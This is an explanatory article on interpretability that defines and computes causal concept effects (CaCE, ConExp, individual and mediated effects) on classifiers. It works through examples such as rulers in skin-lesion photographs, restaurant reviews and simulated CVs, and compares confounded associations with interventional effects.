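# Measuring a concept's causal effect on a model's predictions by intervention

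## What does it mean to intervene on a concept?

A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs into classes. Given a photograph of a mole, a skin-lesion classifier outputs a score for each class, for instance 0.83 for "malignant" and 0.17 for "benign". People who rely on such a model usually want to know which properties of the photograph affected the score, as well as how often the model is right. One way to find out is to change a single property of the input, run the model again and record how far the output shifts. The vocabulary for such experiments comes from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what a drug or a policy causes rather than what tends to occur alongside it.

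Suppose a hospital trains a skin-lesion classifier on photographs in which rulers appear mostly beside malignant lesions. This could happen if dermatologists use rulers to show a lesion's scale (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021, *Skin Deep Unlearning*), but mainly when the lesion worries them. The trained classifier then gives high malignancy scores to photographs with rulers in them, but we don't yet know whether the ruler itself affects the score.

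Real collections contain many rulers. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, annotated ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 magnified skin photographs, and found ruler marks in 3,445 of them, surgical ink in 621 and vignetting (a dark border or dark corners) in 9,187. The diagnosis associated with rulers varies. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites research on ISIC images that linked black frames to malignant lesions but rulers to benign ones, and *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) reports only modest correlations between diagnosis and seven kinds of visual clutter, including rulers. Other links are much stronger. In the images behind *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, coloured patches appear in 8,973 of 19,298 benign cases and in none of the 2,506 malignant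 ones. The ruler that signals cancer is therefore an illustration, and someone studying a particular classifier has to check which diagnosis rulers are associated with in its training data.

### Concepts and artifacts

A concept is a property of an input that a person can name, such as "contains a ruler" or "praises the food". *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) contrasts concepts with low-level features such as pixels. Its examples include objects like cars and bicycles, but also "night time" and "brightness above some threshold". In text, a concept may be a topic, a sentiment or a degree of formality.

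A concept can remain in an input after the pixels or words that express it most obviously are deleted, so it should not be identified with them. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise who a news article is about. If a politician's name were deleted from the article, the classifier would probably still get it right, because the topics and the other names would remain.

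An artifact is a concept that has no bearing on the correct answer but may affect the model's prediction. *CAMEO* (2026) applies the term to the ruler that recurs in the upper-right corner of photographs in HAM10000, one of the collections that make up ISIC 2019, and describes that region as diagnostically irrelevant. A doctor can use the tick marks to measure a lesion's width, which may matter, but the presence of a ruler doesn't make a lesion malignant or benign, even where doctors' habits cause rulers and cancer to appear together. Whether a concept is an artifact depends on the task. The ruler would not be an artifact for a program that checks whether a photograph includes a scale, because its presence would determine the correct answer.

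### Comparing photographs, or changing one

Comparing the classifier's average score on existing photographs with and without rulers doesn't isolate the ruler's effect, because the two groups differ in other ways. The photographs with rulers more often show malignant lesions, which would get high scores anyway.

The distortion can be large. Suppose four in five photographs with a ruler show a malignant lesion, compared with one in five without. Suppose also that the classifier gives every malignant lesion a score of 0.9 and every benign one 0.1, whether or not there is a ruler. The average score is then 0.74 for photographs with rulers and 0.26 for those without, a gap of 0.48 even though rulers have no effect on the classifier's score.

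This is confounding, a link between a concept and a prediction that comes from causes they share rather than from the concept's own effect. Here the shared cause is the lesion's appearance, which prompts the doctor to fetch a ruler and also raises the score.

A classifier trained on confounded data may or may not rely on the confounded features. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe a medical centre that trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so features such as boilerplate text predict the diagnosis in the training records. In their example, the classifier relies on irrelevant formatting, and its accuracy drops on records from new hospitals. Another classifier trained on equally confounded data might rely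 only on the clinical facts, yet both could show the same difference in predictions between records with the boilerplate text and records without it.

The alternative is to take one photograph, add a ruler or remove the one it has, and run the classifier on both versions. The lesion is the same in both, so it can't explain a difference in the score. For surgical ink markings, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used a test set from Heidelberg University that has two images of each of 130 lesions, one with markings and one without. No comparable set with rulers was public, so they superimposed rulers on the unmarked images.

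### How a photograph gets its score

Researchers define "adding a ruler" precisely by using a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each quantity in a situation gets its value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this framework. In the version presented in *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), some quantities come from outside the model, and every other quantity is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to the quantity it affects gives a causal graph, which must not contain loops.

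For the photograph, the model has three steps:

1. Circumstances outside the model (the patient, the clinic, the doctor's habits) determine the concepts: whether the lesion is malignant, whether a ruler lies beside it, whether the frame is dark.
2. The concepts, together with leftover causes such as camera angle and sensor noise, produce the pixels.
3. The classifier computes its output from the pixels.

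Goyal and colleagues write the first two steps as

$$(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, C_1, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I)$$

where the $C$'s are concepts, $I$ is the image, and the two $\epsilon$'s stand for the outside causes. The third step is $f(I)$, with $f$ the classifier.

Concepts can be treated as causes of an image, even though a classifier works from the image to the concept. Goyal and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work on handwriting, in which a person intends to write a 7, the intention causes a hand movement, and the movement leaves an image of a 7. In the same way, the objects, the light and the camera produce the pixels of a street photograph.

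Because of the third step, concepts can affect the output only through the image. The doctor's worry about a lesion can affect the score only if it leaves a trace in the pixels, such as a ruler. Two photographs with identical pixels get the same score, even if they came about in different ways.

The steps also differ in how well we know them. The classifier is a program, and anyone who has it can run it on any image. The process $g$ that turns concepts into pixels may be as complicated as what happens on a city street, or as simple as pasting the same cut-out of a car onto every picture. A concept's effect always depends on this process. A ruler that a doctor lays down by hand, at varying angles and partly in shadow, may change the score less than a clean digital ruler pasted into one corner. A figure for "the effect of rulers" is therefore incomplete without a description of how the rulers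 got into the pictures.

### Setting a concept instead of observing it

Pearl's do-operator distinguishes putting a ruler in a photograph from finding one there. The expression do(C = c) sets concept C to the value c, regardless of what would normally determine it. In the equations, this means computing all the concepts as usual, replacing the value of C with c, and then generating the image. In the graph, it means removing every arrow that points into C and keeping those that point out of it.

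Doctors tend to place a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so the causal graph has an arrow from the lesion, through the doctor's decision, to the ruler. Intervening on the ruler removes that arrow. Every photograph now gets a ruler, whether it shows a benign mole or a melanoma, and the two occur in their normal proportions. The ruler no longer carries any information about the lesion, but it still changes the pixels, which determine the model's output. If scores differ between a world where every photograph has a ruler and one where none does, the ruler caused the difference.

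Observing and setting would give the same answer if nothing linked the ruler to the rest of the picture. Feder and colleagues note in *CausaLM* that the two answers rarely match. Their example is political commentary, where the choice of adjectives depends on which politician the author is writing about, so selecting articles with many positive adjectives also selects for articles about particular politicians.

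Intervening on a single input produces a counterfactual pair, made up of the original input and a version with one concept set to a different value. For a photograph of a patient's lesion, the second version shows how the photograph would look if that concept were different but the patient, lesion and lighting were the same.

We cannot observe such pairs for people. Once a patient has taken a drug, for example, we cannot see how the same patient would have fared without it. In their survey of causal inference for text, Feder and colleagues illustrate this "fundamental problem of causal inference" with an online forum whose managers want to know whether a female profile icon reduces the number of likes a post receives. They could estimate the average effect by randomly choosing the icon for each post, but they could never observe the same post, at the same moment, under both icons.

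We can observe both outcomes for a trained classifier by running it on both versions of a photograph. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and one run doesn't affect the other, so we don't need other photographs to estimate either outcome.

Getting the second input remains hard. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) point out in *CEBaB*, a benchmark of human-edited restaurant reviews, that pairs of texts differing in only one concept are not normally found in existing text, so someone has to make them. For a ruler, pasting may be enough. Goyal and colleagues also consider the effect of the concept "male" on a classifier that recognises doctors. The ideal edit would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position, which takes much more than cutting and pasting.

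### Changing one concept at a time

Intervening on a concept assumes that it can change while the others stay as they are. Goyal and colleagues state this assumption and note that it may fail for mutually exclusive concepts. For example, if "night time" and "midday" are separate concepts of a street scene, nobody can switch "night time" on in a midday photograph and leave "midday" on as well, so the intervention has no meaning as stated. The natural fix is to treat time of day as one concept with several values and ask what happens when midday becomes night.

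Other concepts can occur together but are hard to change separately. Feder and colleagues, whose *CausaLM* rests on the same assumption, observe that an editor can remove the adjectives from an article fairly easily, but that changing the politician is much harder because the topics and much else in the text would have to change too. In photographs, ink may lie on top of the lesion, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that no boundary in the image then separates the two. Removing the ink requires inventing the skin beneath it, and adding ink or a ruler covers skin that the classifier might have used.

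"Everything else stays the same" is also ambiguous. Goyal and colleagues' equations hold the other concepts fixed. Toker and colleagues, in *LIBERTy*, hold fixed only the causes from outside the causal model, so a change to one concept also changes the concepts that depend on it before the new text is generated. Suppose education influences work experience in a set of CVs. Under the first reading, editing a candidate's degree leaves the list of jobs alone. Under the second, the jobs also change, as they would have if the candidate had studied something else. Either edit is a legitimate way to test a hiring model, but the two produce different CVs and may well produce different scores. The choice hardly matters for the ruler, since nothing else in the photograph depends on it.

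### The true label and the prediction

A concept can matter because it affects the true label (the correct answer) or because it affects the model's prediction, and people often confuse the two. For example, placing a ruler beside a mole doesn't change whether the mole is cancerous, but it may change a classifier's score. Whether it does depends on the classifier and can't be determined from knowledge of dermatology.

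The distinction is less obvious in restaurant reviews, where a concept may affect both the label and the model's prediction. A rude waiter can lower the number of stars a meal deserves, and a model that predicts stars from the review may give the waiter more or less weight than people do. Abraham and colleagues therefore define the two effects separately. They measure the effect on the label by comparing the overall ratings that human readers gave to the original review and to its edited version, and the effect on the model by comparing its outputs on the same two texts. Toker and colleagues write the equations that generate the label themselves, so they know how much a candidate's race, for example, affects the label in their simulated data. They can then check whether race affects a model's predictions by the same amount.

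An explanation of a model has to report a concept's effect on the prediction, even when that effect makes no sense to a doctor or a diner. Whether the effect is also a fault depends on how the concept affects the correct label. An artifact by definition has no effect on the correct label, so any change it causes in the model's score is unwanted. A large effect on the predicted stars may be appropriate for a concept like service, and judging it requires knowing how much service matters to the people who rate the meal.

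## How is a concept's causal effect defined and computed?

Goyal and colleagues express a concept's effect on a classifier as an average, the causal concept effect (CaCE). For a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define it as

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C=1)\right] - \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C=0)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $I$ is an image, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, the average over all the images that the generating process $g$ could produce. For rulers, the do(C = 1) term is the average malignancy score when an intervention puts a ruler in every photograph, and the do(C = 0) term is the average when an intervention keeps rulers out of all of them. If these averages are 0.45 and 0.40, the CaCE of rulers is 0.05. Statisticians call the same quantity the average treatment effect and use it to report, for example,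 how much a drug lowers blood pressure on average.

Without the do-operator, the formula would give the conditional difference (ConExp), which compares photographs that happen to have rulers with photographs that don't.

A classifier outputs one score for each class, so CaCE has one entry for each class. When there are two classes and their scores add up to 1, the two entries are equal in size and opposite in sign, so Goyal and colleagues report only one.

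### The effect depends on how the concept gets into the image

The value of CaCE depends on the subscript $g$. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues made images by pasting the same cut-out object, at the same size and in the same place, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. The expected value in that experiment is an average over many rooms but only one appearance of the object. If the object were a dog and the photographs showed real dogs in the rooms, the average would also cover different breeds, poses, distances and shadows.

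Pasting the same ruler into a corner of each image might raise the classifier's malignancy score by 0.10 on average, while rulers that dermatologists place by hand might raise it by only 0.04. Both figures can be correct because they are effects of different interventions. A hospital that wants to know how its own rulers affect the classifier needs the second figure.

Interventions on text need the same care. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rewrite responses, then measure how the change affects the scores given by reward models, which rate the output of language models. They point out that the instruction "rewrite this response to be more helpful" produces different rewrites from one that also asks for additional relevant information. Changing the instruction changes the concept under study, even if the researcher calls it "helpfulness" both times.

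CaCE also depends on which images the average covers. A ruler might raise the score for ambiguous moles but make no difference for obvious melanomas. The same classifier would then have a smaller CaCE at a clinic that mostly sees obvious melanomas than at one that mostly sees ambiguous moles.

### Computing the average

When researchers control the generating process, they can compute CaCE from counterfactual pairs. For each pair, they subtract the model's score without the concept from its score with the concept, then average the differences across pairs. The order of subtraction matters because some original images have the concept and others lack it. If researchers always subtracted the original's score from the edited version's, the differences from adding and removing the concept would have opposite signs and could cancel out.

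The two inputs in each pair must differ in the intended concept and little else. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) states this condition for an image generator that adds or removes one structure of a skin lesion. If the generator meets the condition, the resulting change in the classifier's output is an interventional effect.

CaCE doesn't require pairs. A researcher could split the photographs at random, put rulers in one half, remove any rulers from the other half and compare the two average scores, as in a drug trial. The average difference within pairs equals the difference between the average scores with and without rulers, so this procedure estimates the same quantity. It is less precise because the two halves contain different lesions, and it doesn't show how any single photograph's score changed.

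### Concepts with more than two values

For a concept with several values, Goyal and colleagues define CaCE for a pair of values $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f, a, b) = \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C=a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_g\left[f(I) \mid do(C=b)\right]$$

In CEBaB's restaurant reviews, for instance, the concept "food" is positive, negative or, if the review gives no opinion of the food, unknown. In 2022 Abraham and colleagues measured the concept's effect on a version of the language model BERT that they had trained to predict ratings of one to five stars. Changing the food from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average. Changing it from negative to unknown raised the rating by 1.00, and from positive to unknown lowered it by 0.82. Each reverse change has the same effect with the opposite sign.

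By definition, the effect of going from negative to positive equals the effect of going from negative to unknown plus the effect of going from unknown to positive. The measured values for the two steps add up to 1.00 + 0.82 = 1.82, slightly less than the 1.90 measured for going directly from negative to positive, because each average comes from a different set of edited reviews.

Goyal and colleagues also give a version that compares one base value $b$ with all the others at once:

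$$\text{CaCE}(C, f, b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n \neq b} \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C=n)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid do(C=b)\right]$$

The formula sums $N-1$ terms for a concept with $N$ values but divides by $N$, which causes errors whether the subtraction comes after the sum or inside it. Suppose a concept has three values and no effect, so the average score is 0.6 under each. If the subtraction comes after the sum, the formula gives (0.6 + 0.6)/3 − 0.6 = −0.2 instead of zero. If the subtraction is inside the sum, the formula correctly gives zero here but shrinks every real effect to $(N-1)/N$ of its true size. This is a loss of a third for three values and about 8% for the 13 colours in one of the paper's experiments. Dividing by $N-1$ fixes both problems. The pairwise form avoids them and also shows the effect of each change of value.

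### The effect on a single input

A patient or a doctor may care less about the average than about one photograph. The individual causal concept effect (ICaCE) is the change in the model's output for one input when its concept goes from $c$ to $c'$. Toker and colleagues write it as

$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x_\varepsilon, c \to c') = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C=c', \mathcal{E}=\varepsilon)\right] - f(x_\varepsilon)$$

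where $x_\varepsilon$ is the original input and $\varepsilon$ is the set of outside causes that produced it, such as the patient, the camera angle and the lighting. The intervention changes the concept and keeps those causes as they were.

In practice, researchers use the empirical version, which is the model's output on the edited input minus its output on the original:

$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}}_f = f(x') - f(x)$$

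The hat marks it as an estimate. The definition uses an expected value because the same circumstances could lead to more than one input. A diner who had the same meal with a ruder waiter might describe it in many ways, and an editor writes only one. Toker and colleagues remove this uncertainty from their simulated data by recording every outside cause and having a language model write the texts with random sampling turned off. Each change of concept then leads to exactly one new text, so the estimate equals the defined quantity.

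Both outputs and their difference are vectors with one entry for each class. Suppose a model assigns a restaurant review the probabilities (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2) for one to five stars. After an editor changes the review to make the waiter rude, the probabilities are (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0). The individual effect is then (+0.1, +0.2, +0.2, −0.3, −0.2). Its entries add up to zero because each set of probabilities adds up to 1. Recording only the most probable rating would show a drop from four stars to three, but not how much each probability changed.

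A concept's individual effects can vary a great deal between classifiers and images. Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to tell women from men in photographs of celebrities and used a generative model to remove the eyeglasses from some of the pictures. They trained one classifier on a set in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave one photograph a score for "woman" of 0.88 with glasses and 0.40 without them, an effect of 0.48. They trained another on a set in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men wore glasses. For the photograph they show from that set, the score was 0.94 with glasses and 0.92 without them, an effect of 0.02.

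### Which question does each quantity answer?

In an appendix to CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues distinguish three effects by what they measure. The individual effect measures how the predicted rating of one particular review would change if the food had been bad. The average effect, CaCE, measures how bad food changes predicted ratings across dining experiences in general. The absolute causal concept effect measures how much food quality matters to the model overall, regardless of which of its values changes and in which direction.

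The absolute effect is the average of CaCE over every pair of values, ignoring minus signs. For food and the BERT model, this is (1.90 + 1.00 + 0.82)/3 = 1.24 stars. If the signs were kept, the average over both directions would always be zero, because reversing a change gives the opposite effect.

Abraham and colleagues base their main measure on the individual effect because they think the central question is what caused a model's output for an actual input. Another reason to look at individual effects is that averages can hide them.

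### When individual effects cancel out

Suppose that an auditor pastes a ruler into four photographs and records the malignancy score before and after:

| Photograph | Score without ruler | Score with ruler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.30 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.20 |

The mean change is zero, so the estimated CaCE is zero. But the ruler changes the classifier's score for every photograph, and the mean absolute change (ignoring signs) is 0.20. If the clinic treats scores above 0.5 as malignant, the ruler changes photograph A from benign to malignant and photograph C from malignant to benign. A zero average therefore shows only that the artifact doesn't raise or lower scores overall, and it can still affect individual scores.

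The absolute effect from CEBaB is also zero here, because it takes the absolute value only after averaging over the inputs, when the four changes have already cancelled out. The same thing happens in the ranking of concepts by overall importance that Toker and colleagues use as a reference. They add up the absolute values of CaCE across the classes, so a concept with opposite effects on different inputs would come last.

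Detecting such a concept requires dropping the signs of each input's effects before averaging. Toker and colleagues do this with a separate sensitivity score, which sums the absolute entries of ICaCE for one example and one change of concept, and then average the scores. For the four photographs, the average would be 0.40 rather than 0.20, because each change appears twice, once in the "malignant" entry and once in the "benign" entry.

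Papers measure the size of an effect on different scales. Summing the absolute changes in class probabilities gives a maximum of 2, regardless of the number of classes. Goyal and colleagues instead average the absolute changes over the classes, so the maximum for a classifier of the ten digits is 0.2. An effect of 0.1 would be half the maximum on their scale but a twentieth of the maximum on the summed scale.

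The mean absolute change can be slightly above zero even when the concept has no effect, because almost any edit moves a score a little and these small movements can't cancel out once their signs are removed. Reporting both the mean change and the mean absolute change is safer, and reporting the full distribution of individual effects is better still.

### Adding an artifact and removing one

An auditor can test for an effect of rulers by adding them to photographs that lack them, or by removing them from photographs that have them. These two tests cover different populations. Reber and colleagues use the standard names from causal inference, which come from the study of treatments. Photographs that already have a ruler are "treated" and the rest are "untreated". If $I_1$ is the version of a photograph with a ruler and $I_0$ is the version without one, the two effects are

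$$\text{effect on the treated} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I_1) - f(I_0) \mid C = 1\right]$$

$$\text{effect on the untreated} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I_1) - f(I_0) \mid C = 0\right]$$

Removing the ruler from photographs that have one estimates the effect on the treated, and inserting a ruler into photographs that lack one estimates the effect on the untreated. In both cases, the effect is the score with the ruler minus the score without it, so if removing a ruler lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.95, the effect is +0.03. Selecting photographs by whether they have a ruler doesn't reintroduce confounding, because the auditor compares each photograph only with its own edited version.

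Reber and colleagues warn that the two effects can differ substantially and that there is no general reason to expect them to agree. One cause is that scores can't go above 1. Many classifiers compute an internal sum $s$ and turn it into a probability with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose that a ruler always adds exactly 1 to $s$:

- The photographs with rulers mostly show melanomas, and without the ruler their sum would be 3. The ruler raises it to 4, and the score goes from 0.95 to 0.98. The effect on the treated is 0.03.
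- The photographs without rulers mostly show harmless moles, and their sum is −1. A ruler would raise it to 0, and the score would go from 0.27 to 0.50. The effect on the untreated is 0.23.

The ruler has the same effect inside the classifier in both cases, but an auditor who only removed rulers would find almost no effect on the probability. Reporting the change in $s$ instead of the change in probability would remove this difference. Other differences would remain, for example if the classifier responded to rulers only beside small lesions.

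The average effect combines the two according to how common the artifact is. If $p$ is the share of photographs that have a ruler, then

$$\text{CaCE} = p \times \text{effect on the treated} + (1-p) \times \text{effect on the untreated}$$

About 14% of the photographs in ISIC 2019 have ruler marks, so the CaCE in the example is 0.14 × 0.03 + 0.86 × 0.23 ≈ 0.20. Banning rulers at a clinic with these photographs would lower the model's average score by only 0.004, while requiring a ruler in every photograph would raise it by about 0.198. CaCE is the sum of these two effects because it compares having a ruler in every photograph with having one in none. Which effect is most useful depends on which change someone is considering.

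Some studies mix the two directions in other proportions. In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) edit medical images to test whether classifiers rely on pacemakers, chest drains or rulers. Their test set has equal numbers of images with and without the artifact, and they remove it from the first group and add it to the second. A balanced set is sensible for comparing classifiers, but averaging over it weights the two effects equally, which would give 0.13 instead of 0.20 in the ruler example.

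The combined figure also assumes that adding and removing a concept are the same intervention in opposite directions, which is often untrue for photographs. To remove a ruler, an auditor has to erase a real one and invent the skin underneath, whereas the added rulers may all be copies of one digital image. The weighted average then combines the effects of two different generating processes, so reporting each effect separately is more informative.

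### Total and direct effects

In the simulated CVs of Toker and colleagues, education influences work experience. This makes work experience a mediator, a concept that depends on the one under study and itself affects the input. The total effect of education includes the resulting change in work experience, while the direct effect keeps work experience unchanged.

Let $m$ be the original value of the mediator, and $m'$ the value it would take after the concept changes from $c$ to $c'$. For a single input, the two effects are

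$$\text{direct effect} = f(g(c', m, \varepsilon)) - f(g(c, m, \varepsilon))$$

$$\text{total effect} = f(g(c', m', \varepsilon)) - f(g(c, m, \varepsilon))$$

Suppose a hiring model gives a CV a score of 0.50. The score would be 0.55 if the candidate had a better degree but the same jobs, and 0.70 if the candidate also had the better jobs that the degree would have led to. The direct effect of the degree is therefore 0.05, and the total effect is 0.20. A concept that influences both education and the text, such as gender in these CVs, stays fixed in both calculations, because changing someone's degree doesn't change their gender.

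The difference between total and direct effects matters in an audit for discrimination. In the same simulated data, gender influences the candidate's true quality label only through mediators such as education and work experience. A hiring model that judged candidates only by those qualifications would show a total effect of gender but no direct effect. A direct effect would mean that the model responds to gender itself or to the wording that conveys it.

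Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, calculated both versions for classifiers of celebrity faces. They measured the probability that a change would be enough to flip the classification, rather than CaCE, but the same distinction applies. One classifier labeled faces as attractive or unattractive. Among young women without makeup whom it had labeled unattractive, adding makeup flipped the label with a probability of 0.353 when the other concepts stayed fixed, and 0.410 when the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows could change in response to the makeup.

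In a single-photograph example from Bjøru and colleagues, a second classifier labelled a woman as young. It still did so after a generative model made her older without changing her hair colour or adding glasses, so the direct change had zero probability of flipping the prediction. In the causal model, however, ageing also makes grey hair and glasses more likely, and the classifier labelled the versions with either of these as old. When Bjøru and colleagues included these indirect effects, the probability of a flip was 0.121. This total effect depends on assumptions about how concepts influence one another. The researchers learned the causal graph partly from data and used a language model to choose the direction of its arrows.

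The name CaCE refers to a direct effect in the equations of Goyal and colleagues and to a total effect in those of Toker and colleagues. The two effects are equal only when the concept has no mediators or the mediators don't affect the model's predictions.

Pasting an artifact into an image estimates its direct effect, because the rest of the image stays the same. Weng and colleagues aim for this when they add a pacemaker to a chest X-ray without altering the rest of the patient's anatomy. For a ruler, the direct effect normally equals the total effect. The two would differ if doctors moved the camera closer to make a ruler's marks legible and the closer framing affected the score. Pasting in a ruler would miss the effect of the framing.

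## Why can a concept that predicts the output have no effect on it?

An auditor can compute the conditional difference (ConExp) from existing photographs, without editing any of them. Goyal and colleagues define it as the formula for CaCE without the do-operators:

$$\text{ConExp}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid C=1\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(I) \mid C=0\right]$$

In the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), an association is a difference between two separate groups, while a causal effect is a difference between one group's outcomes under two treatments. In the book's example, 7 of the 13 patients who received a heart transplant died, compared with 3 of the 7 who didn't. But 10 of the 20 patients would have died whether all or none of them had received a transplant, so transplants had no effect on the overall risk. The death rates could still differ between the groups if sicker patients were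 more likely to get transplants.

### The two parts of ConExp

As before, let $I_1$ be the version of a photograph with a ruler and $I_0$ the version without one. Existing photographs supply $f(I_1)$ only where there is a ruler and $f(I_0)$ only where there isn't, so ConExp is the average of $f(I_1)$ in the first group minus the average of $f(I_0)$ in the second. Subtracting and adding $\mathbb{E}[f(I_0) \mid C=1]$, the average score that the photographs with rulers would get if someone took the rulers out, gives

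$$\text{ConExp} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[f(I_1) - f(I_0) \mid C=1\right]}_{\text{effect on the treated}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[f(I_0) \mid C=1\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(I_0) \mid C=0\right]}_{\text{baseline difference}}$$

The baseline difference is the gap that the two groups would show if neither had any rulers. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on experiments in economics, derives the same equation and calls this term selection bias. In its example, a US survey asked people to rate their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). People who had recently stayed in hospital averaged 2.79, while everyone else averaged 2.07. This is more likely because sick people go to hospital than because hospitals make people sicker.

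CaCE averages over all photographs, not only those with rulers, so a third term separates it from ConExp. In the version given in *Unconfoundedness*, another textbook chapter, with $p$ as the share of photographs that have a ruler,

$$\text{ConExp} - \text{CaCE} = \text{baseline difference} + (1-p)\left(\text{effect on the treated} - \text{effect on the untreated}\right)$$

In the earlier example, a ruler always adds 1 to the classifier's internal sum. Photographs with rulers score 0.98 and would score 0.95 without them, while the other photographs score 0.27. ConExp is therefore 0.71, but rulers cause only 0.03 of that, and the other 0.68 is the baseline difference. CaCE is about 0.20.

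### A classifier that ignores rulers

The classifier described earlier, which gives every malignant lesion 0.9 and every benign one 0.1 with or without a ruler, had a ConExp of 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48. Suppose its test set has 1,000 malignant and 1,000 benign lesions, with rulers beside 800 of the malignant ones and 200 of the benign ones. Adding a ruler to every photograph that lacks one gives an average score of 0.50, because half the lesions are malignant. Removing every ruler also gives 0.50, so the causal effect is 0 and ConExp is entirely baseline difference.

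For any classifier that ignores rulers and scores each lesion only by its class, ConExp is the difference in malignancy rate between lesions with and without a ruler (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6) multiplied by the difference between the malignant and benign scores (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8), which gives 0.48. A perfect classifier, with scores of 1 and 0, would have a ConExp of 0.60. A classifier that diagnoses better therefore appears more influenced by rulers, even though it still ignores them.

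ConExp can also have the wrong sign. Suppose instead that rulers appear beside 20% of malignant and 80% of benign lesions, and that a ruler raises every score by 0.10, from 0.8 to 0.9 for malignant lesions and from 0.1 to 0.2 for benign ones. The average score is then 0.34 for photographs with rulers and 0.66 for those without, so ConExp is −0.32. An auditor who looked only at ConExp would conclude that rulers lower the score. *Causal Inference* gives a medical example in which aspirin halves the risk of death, but the patients who take it die more often because doctors prescribe it to people at high risk.

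A concept can predict the output without affecting it even when the concept isn't an artifact. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a model that responds only to an animal's colour, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. If the model outputs 1 for white animals and 0 for black ones, the ConExp of "cat" is 0.8, but replacing a white cat with a white dog would not change the output.

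More data doesn't bring ConExp closer to the causal effect. With the 2,000 photographs above, a 95% confidence interval for ConExp runs from about 0.45 to 0.51. With 200,000 photographs, it runs from about 0.477 to 0.483, which is a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Such intervals cover only random error, and *Causal Inference* warns that they become too narrow as samples grow, because bias from confounding doesn't shrink. The hospital survey had nearly 98,000 respondents, and the difference in health was almost 59 times its standard error.

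### Experiments with a known effect

Goyal and colleagues tested how much ConExp differs from the true effect by building images in which they controlled the concept, so that they could calculate CaCE exactly. They also computed a TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score, which is the share of a class's images for which moving the network's internal representation slightly towards the concept raises the score for that class.

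Goyal and colleagues' simplest images each contained one red or green bar, and the concept was the bar's colour. For each of several colour splits, they trained a new small network of three fully connected layers to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They then switched the colour of each test bar and recorded the change in output.

The experiment with pasted objects used a network that had already learned 365 types of scene and was then trained further to tell bathrooms from showers. The concept was the presence of the object, which was pasted into different proportions of the bathroom and shower images.

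| Images | Share with the concept, first class / second class | True effect | ConExp | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars (horizontal / vertical, concept: red) | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes (bathroom / shower, concept: object) | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| | 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.49 | 0.944 |
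| | 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| | 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.841 | 1.000 |

ConExp was higher than the causal effect in every row, by 0.21 to 0.50 for the bars and by 0.10 to 0.19 for the scenes, so no fixed correction would make it equal the effect.

For the bars, the colour split alone nearly determines ConExp. If the two classes are equally common and the test images have the same split as the training images, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would have a ConExp of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98 in the four rows. The measured values are 0.21, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00, even though three of the four networks relied considerably on colour. Someone who already knew the split would therefore learn very little about the network from ConExp.

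In the third experiment, Goyal and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own typical colour and drew each image's colour at random around it, with a spread that varied across seven datasets. A narrow spread made colour a reliable clue to the digit. They then recoloured the test digits and measured the effect on their averaged scale, which has a maximum of 0.2 for ten digits. The true effect of colour was 0.094 at the narrowest spread and 0.058 at the widest, while ConExp was 0.154 and 0.118. Across the seven datasets, ConExp was 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect. TCAV scores fell from 0.16 to 0.117.

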